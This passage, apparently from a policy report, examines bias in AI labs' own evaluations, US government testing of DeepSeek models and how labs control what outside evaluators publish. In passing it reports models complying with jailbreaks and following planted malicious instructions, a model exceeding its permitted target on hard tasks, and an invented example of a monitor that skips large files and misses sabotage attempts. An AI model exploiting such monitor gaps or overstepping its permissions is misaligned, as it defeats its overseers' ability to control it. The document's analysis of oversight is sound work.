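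Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage because Anthropic had used similar automated audits while developing it and could fix the problems they found. Those fixes make the model safer in the ways Petri measures, but a competitor may have put the same effort into problems that Petri misses. Given this advantage and Sonnet 4.5's narrow lead, readers should treat the two models as tied. Anyone can check the ranking by rerunning Petri with different scenarios or another lab's model as the grader.

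Anthropic checked its grader when it tested models for political even-handedness in November 2025. It gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political positions and measured whether the model treated both sides alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 scored 96%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.1 at 95% and Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two models agreed on 92% of the answers, compared with 85% agreement among people. Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions, and all of this together is about as much as a lab can do alone.

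OpenAI made a much broader claim in September 2026, when it called GPT-6 Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Its evidence included a new test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement over OpenAI's previous model, but it can't show that Astra is better aligned than Claude or Gemini, because the comparison includes neither.

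### Tests that rank a competitor first

Labs sometimes publish results in which a competitor's model beats their own. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work that graders judged as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

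PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers. With a simple harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. OpenAI then tried a harness that made the agents keep working instead of finishing early, and o1 rose to 24.4% while Claude fell to 16.1%. OpenAI published both results, although it could have published only the one in which its own model scored higher.

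These examples show that labs don't always rig their own tests, but, like the 2025 exchange, they provide little evidence about the average bias. A lab can also benefit from losing, since it can announce an improvement when its next model catches up. Research teams tend to have more freedom than the people who prepare a launch, so a score from a research paper deserves somewhat more trust than one from an advertisement for a new model.

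The measured effects suggest that bias enters more through the choice of harness than through grader favoritism. Changing the harness changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points and reversed the ranking on PaperBench, while grader favoritism reached 10 points at most. None of these cases involved a made-up score. When a lab's model leads by a few points in the lab's own table, the choice of harness is usually a more likely explanation than dishonesty, so it makes sense to check the harness first.

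### American tests of Chinese models

Governments can have a stake in a comparison too. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the White House had told the department in its AI plan to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. DeepSeek's weights are public, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test the models.

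CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American ones on almost every benchmark. The safety gaps were much wider. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted.

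The jailbreak result is easy to check, because anyone can download the same weights and try it. The choice of topics is easier to criticize. CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, and DeepSeek's did so about four times as often as the American models. CAISI did not run a matching test for American government narratives. This is the kind of gap we would expect from an evaluator inside the executive branch, based on the earlier argument about secret loyalties.

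METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, also without the companies' involvement. It asked a narrower question, how long a task the models could complete on their own, and used much the same tasks and scoring as for American models. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. METR has no duty to promote American companies, though it receives free tokens from several of them.

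| | CAISI, September 2025 | METR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Capability, cost, security and political content | Length of task the model can do alone |
| Stake in the result | Part of a department that promotes American industry | Free tokens and access from American labs |
| Main finding | DeepSeek behind on nearly everything, and far less secure | DeepSeek roughly half a year or more behind |
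| Can outsiders repeat it? | Yes for the public benchmarks, since the weights are public | Partly, since some tasks are private |

METR and CAISI agree that DeepSeek was behind, which makes CAISI's capability finding more believable. METR didn't test security or political content, so it offers no support for the findings that Lutnick relied on most. In 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency interested only in promoting American products would have had good reason to leave out the cost comparison.

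### What selective publication hides

A table of benchmark scores can mislead even when every score is accurate, because the lab chooses which benchmarks to include. Suppose two models are equally good, and each wins any given benchmark half the time. If a lab picks ten benchmarks in advance, its model has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning all ten. If the lab runs twenty and publishes its model's best ten results, the chance that all ten are wins is 59%.

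An Anthropic model comes first in thirteen of the fourteen rows of the Fable 5.2 table. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first in the other row, AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. This doesn't prove that the lab chose favorable comparisons, because a lab tends to launch a model when it is ahead, and its competitors' models in the table are older. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out the same month, isn't in the table.

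Labs can also select among versions of a model. LMArena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their ratings had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would score about 20 points too high. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but that doesn't make the count of 27 wrong. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

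Missing results are easier to spot when a lab has published results from the same test before. OpenAI created GDPval and used it to compare its models with competitors', but it reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The article points out that the omission left open whether Astra met the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence. The score may have been disappointing, or OpenAI may have decided that human grading was too slow or expensive.

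A reader can find other gaps by comparing two labs' launch tables for tests that appear in only one. OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Astra includes ARC-AGI-3, while the table on Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 leaves it out. Fable leads that test when both models use the standard harness, but its score of about 80% would have looked poor to customers who had already seen OpenAI's 99.9%.

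## Settling who controls what is published

Labs choose what goes into their own launch tables, and they often have a say in what outside evaluators publish. Editorial control is the right to decide what a published evaluation contains. Even without changing a report's conclusions, a lab can make an unwelcome one less convincing by removing the evidence for it.

### How trade secrets become a reason to edit

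Labs mostly justify cutting material from published evaluations by saying it would help their competitors. This concern is reasonable, because the evidence that best shows a risk is sometimes what a competitor would most like to see. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs said that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

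The overlap is large when an evaluator measures how much AI is speeding up a lab's research. It is much smaller when the evaluator tests whether a model gives out instructions for making weapons, because the results reveal little about how the lab built the model. Parts of that test may be worth keeping secret, but for public safety rather than commercial reasons.

Anthropic cut parts of METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research speed for commercial reasons. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), told a House of Commons committee that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and that Anthropic couldn't give the committee the unredacted report either. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The commercial argument for withholding information from a committee is weaker than for withholding it from the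 public, since a committee doesn't train models and can take evidence in private. But Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so it probably didn't make the cuts to hide a disagreement.

In a cross-lab test, the tester may also want material cut from the report. Suppose a lab called Alder tests a model from its competitor Birch and learns how Birch made a stage of training cheaper. If the report leaves this out, Alder is the only competitor that knows. Both labs then prefer secrecy, and nobody involved in deciding what to publish represents the readers.

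### Telling a justified cut from a convenient one

The most useful question is what a competitor or an attacker could do with the passage. Often a vaguer sentence protects the secret and keeps the finding, as in these invented examples:

| Sentence in the draft | Who could use it | What the report could print |
|---|---|---|
| The last training stage used 40,000 chips for 31 days | A competitor planning its own training | The stage was larger than the lab's previous one |
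| The monitor skips any file over 2 megabytes | Anyone trying to evade the monitor, including a model | The monitor misses one common type of activity |
| The monitor missed 30 of 100 sabotage attempts | Mostly customers and regulators | The same sentence |
| Managers approved the launch before the safety team had finished | Mostly journalists and lawyers | The same sentence |

A lab could truthfully call all four sentences non-public. Competitors' sales staff might quote the last two, as they might any bad result, but neither would help anyone build a better model.

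It also helps to check whether the lab publishes the same kind of fact when it makes the lab look good. A lab that advertised its monitor's success rate last year can't easily claim that this year's rate is a trade secret.

An evaluator can also count how many favorable and unfavorable findings the lab wants to remove. Suppose a draft has 20 of each, and the lab cuts ten. If the cuts had nothing to do with whether a finding was favorable, nine or more of the ten would be unfavorable only about 0.4% of the time. A lopsided count is a good reason to ask the lab to explain each cut, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since unfavorable findings may contain more details that attackers could use. Readers can't do this calculation because they don't see what was removed.

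Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a difficult real case. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. That extra uncertainty would be almost useless to a competitor, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave it out. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence did match its best guess. Readers learned of the difference in November because METR had seen both versions and could describe it.

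### The October 2026 dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On October 13 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the labs feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

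According to Stan, the two sources said both labs wanted strict control over what was published until at least October 5. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what methods to use, what to conclude and what to publish. New evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports during an initial period while they get to know the models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were substantial.

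On October 15 Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and said that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's conclusions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR therefore controlled its conclusions but not which evidence for them could be published, and the heavy redactions followed three weeks later.

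Anthropic's rule for new evaluators, a group that seems to include Accenture, is harder to defend. Sign-off lets the lab block a report that is accurate but unwelcome, and new evaluators have the most to lose from annoying the lab. They do make more mistakes, which a lab has a fair interest in correcting, but a right to comment would catch the same mistakes. If a lab insists on sign-off, the contract should end it after a fixed number of reports, since otherwise the lab decides when an evaluator stops being new.

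### What the contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, alongside its policy of offering to pay them. The contracts allow testers to publish research only after they submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says the review is meant to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the publication clause in the excerpts doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds.

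The definition of confidential information matters even more, because it covers unreleased models, everything they output, and the tester's own work based on them. It also treats each version of a model separately. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the released version stop being confidential under this definition, but results from a version without safeguards, which customers never get, presumably remain confidential. If OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release, a tester would still need permission to publish its findings. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it might not be free to tell readers about the approval clause.

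When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the text. In a footnote, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential material. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If the understanding ever failed, readers might never find out, because OpenAI could block the post disclosing it.

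The four labs that participated in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve its text, but each could remove non-public information about itself. Each lab got a courtesy copy a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. The report includes a redaction statement, which states that, apart from cuts noted in the text, no lab removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

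A redaction statement depends on the evaluator's judgement of which cuts are important. METR admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without mention. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to cuts, partly to protect its relationships with the labs. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful editor would do the same, but readers can't tell whether METR was as strict with flattering claims.

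In its later work at Anthropic, METR gave a better account of what was withheld. It could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR still found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Apollo Research and OpenAI agreed on the newest terms in November, and Mowshowitz quotes them. OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is reasonable because an employee may be wrong about something outside their own job. It also lets OpenAI refuse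 to confirm an embarrassing truth, although Apollo may then report the refusal.

| Arrangement | What the lab can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Approve or refuse publication | Little, apart from an exception for results from released models |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Block conclusions that rely on non-public information | An informal understanding |
| Frontier Risk Report | Cut non-public information about itself | No approval right, and a redaction statement |
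| METR at Anthropic | Cut any non-public information | METR can say what kind of evidence is missing |
| Anthropic's new evaluators | Review and sign off the report | Anthropic's promise that this is for a learning period |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Ask for cuts, and decline to confirm what staff said | No cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable |

These clauses govern what a lab can force an evaluator to do, but evaluators also change reports voluntarily. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI commented on the investigation, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Some of those changes may have made the report more accurate. A list of redactions wouldn't show them, so evaluators should also publish a summary of what they changed after the lab commented.

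Labs with these powers have still allowed evaluators to publish serious criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a lab it depends on, but it doesn't show how often other evaluators have given way to labs.

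### The dismissals at OpenAI

A lab can also affect a report by limiting what its staff tell the evaluator. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

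The three fired researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of his job, and got no further details. In the letter, they said that Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

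On October 9, OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what the three had shared.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break an information rule while doing their assigned job. The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure what is allowed will probably tell an evaluator less, and a redaction statement can't list information the evaluator never received.

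A lab can reduce the uncertainty with little effort. Before an evaluation starts, it can name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, write down what they may share without asking, and promise not to punish honest mistakes within those limits. The lab could abuse this by naming only loyal managers, so the evaluator should be able to add people to the list.

### Terms that would limit the editing

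A contract should start by listing the only grounds on which a lab can cut text from the evaluator's report. The list could cover training methods, the size of training runs, security holes that the lab hasn't fixed, dangerous instructions, personal data and other companies' secrets. Anthropic's stated ground, information that could accelerate other developers, is too broad for such a list, because almost any detail of how a lab works might help another developer a little. Labs can also stretch a narrow ground. A lab could cut every finding about a weak monitor by calling it an unfixed security hole, so it should have to offer a vaguer sentence in place of each one it removes. Evaluators can misuse the list too, by publishing a secret that doesn't quite fit any item.

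Cuts should expire as well. One of OpenAI's published excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. A lab could call nearly everything a trade secret. A better rule would restore each cut after a year unless the lab justifies it again, though labs might then give the same reason every year.

The lab also needs a deadline. Two weeks is enough for most reports, and if the lab doesn't answer in time, the evaluator can publish. OpenAI's published clause requires written approval but sets no time limit, so OpenAI could block a report by not answering. Even with a deadline, a lab might send 200 objections on the last afternoon or claim that every small revision restarts the two weeks, so the contract should allow only one extension, of at most a week. An evaluator could also abuse the deadline by sending a very long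 draft just before a holiday, so the two sides should agree on the delivery date in advance.

The published report should state how many cuts were made and which conclusions they affect. It might say, "The lab asked for 14 cuts and we accepted 11. Of our six conclusions, the second and fifth rest mainly on evidence that readers can't see." The count alone is easy to manipulate, since a lab can remove ten pages in a single cut, and an evaluator can fill a draft with secrets so that the lab has to request many cuts and looks evasive. The statement about conclusions is more useful because it tells readers which ones they have to take largely on trust, but an evaluator that wants the lab to invite it back may understate how much the cuts matter.

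When the evaluator and the lab disagree about what to publish, a neutral referee who can read both versions should decide. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report is a partial precedent. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR commented publicly on the cuts. But METR could only comment, and it hopes to keep working with Anthropic.

A referee who tends to split the difference rewards exaggeration. A lab that needs five cuts can ask for ten and expect to get about five. In some American baseball salary disputes, the arbitrator must instead pick one side's figure. Under a similar rule, the lab and the evaluator would each submit a version of the disputed passages, and the referee would have to choose one. A lab that asked for ten cuts would risk getting only what the evaluator had offered. A rich lab could still wear down a small evaluator by appealing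 everything, so the losing side should pay the referee.

A suitable referee is hard to find. A government institute has the security clearances and, in some cases, the expertise, but it may not be neutral. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. Through such an arrangement, an administration that favored one lab could learn the other labs' secrets or pressure the referee. A retired judge with technical advisers would be further from politics, but the advisers would need to have no ties to either lab.

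### Urgent warnings

Some findings are too urgent to hold for two weeks while a lab comments. The seven-day rule proposed earlier for two competing labs would let a tester go to a government institute if the developer left a serious danger unfixed. An outside evaluator's confidentiality clause needs the same exception. The evaluator should also be able to warn other labs when their models probably share the flaw, for example if a new attack gets past the safeguards of several models. Those labs need to know what kind of attack it is and how to test for it, but not how the first lab trained its model.

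Competitors have a reason to abuse this route. A lab that tests another's model could call an ordinary flaw urgent in the week of a launch, and Amazon's warning about Anthropic's models shows how much a government may do in response. Even honest evaluators will raise many false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 findings are truly urgent, and an evaluator flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will send 18 genuine warnings and 49 false ones, so about 27% of its warnings will be genuine. A regulator should therefore treat a warning as a reason to repeat the test within days, and restrict the model only if the second test confirms the result or the danger is too great to wait.

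A lab may also use a warning to bury a finding, by arguing that nobody can discuss it in public once a regulator has the file. The contract should let the evaluator publish the date of each warning and the type of danger after 90 days, but not the method. The referee could grant a delay if the lab hasn't fixed the flaw by then.

### Laws that require publication

From January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits check whether a company complies with its obligations, so they may not cover everything an evaluator would want to report. The developer is also responsible for publishing the summary, which can be accurate and still omit the auditor's main concern.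 An auditor should insist on a contractual right to publish its own correction if the summary misleads readers.
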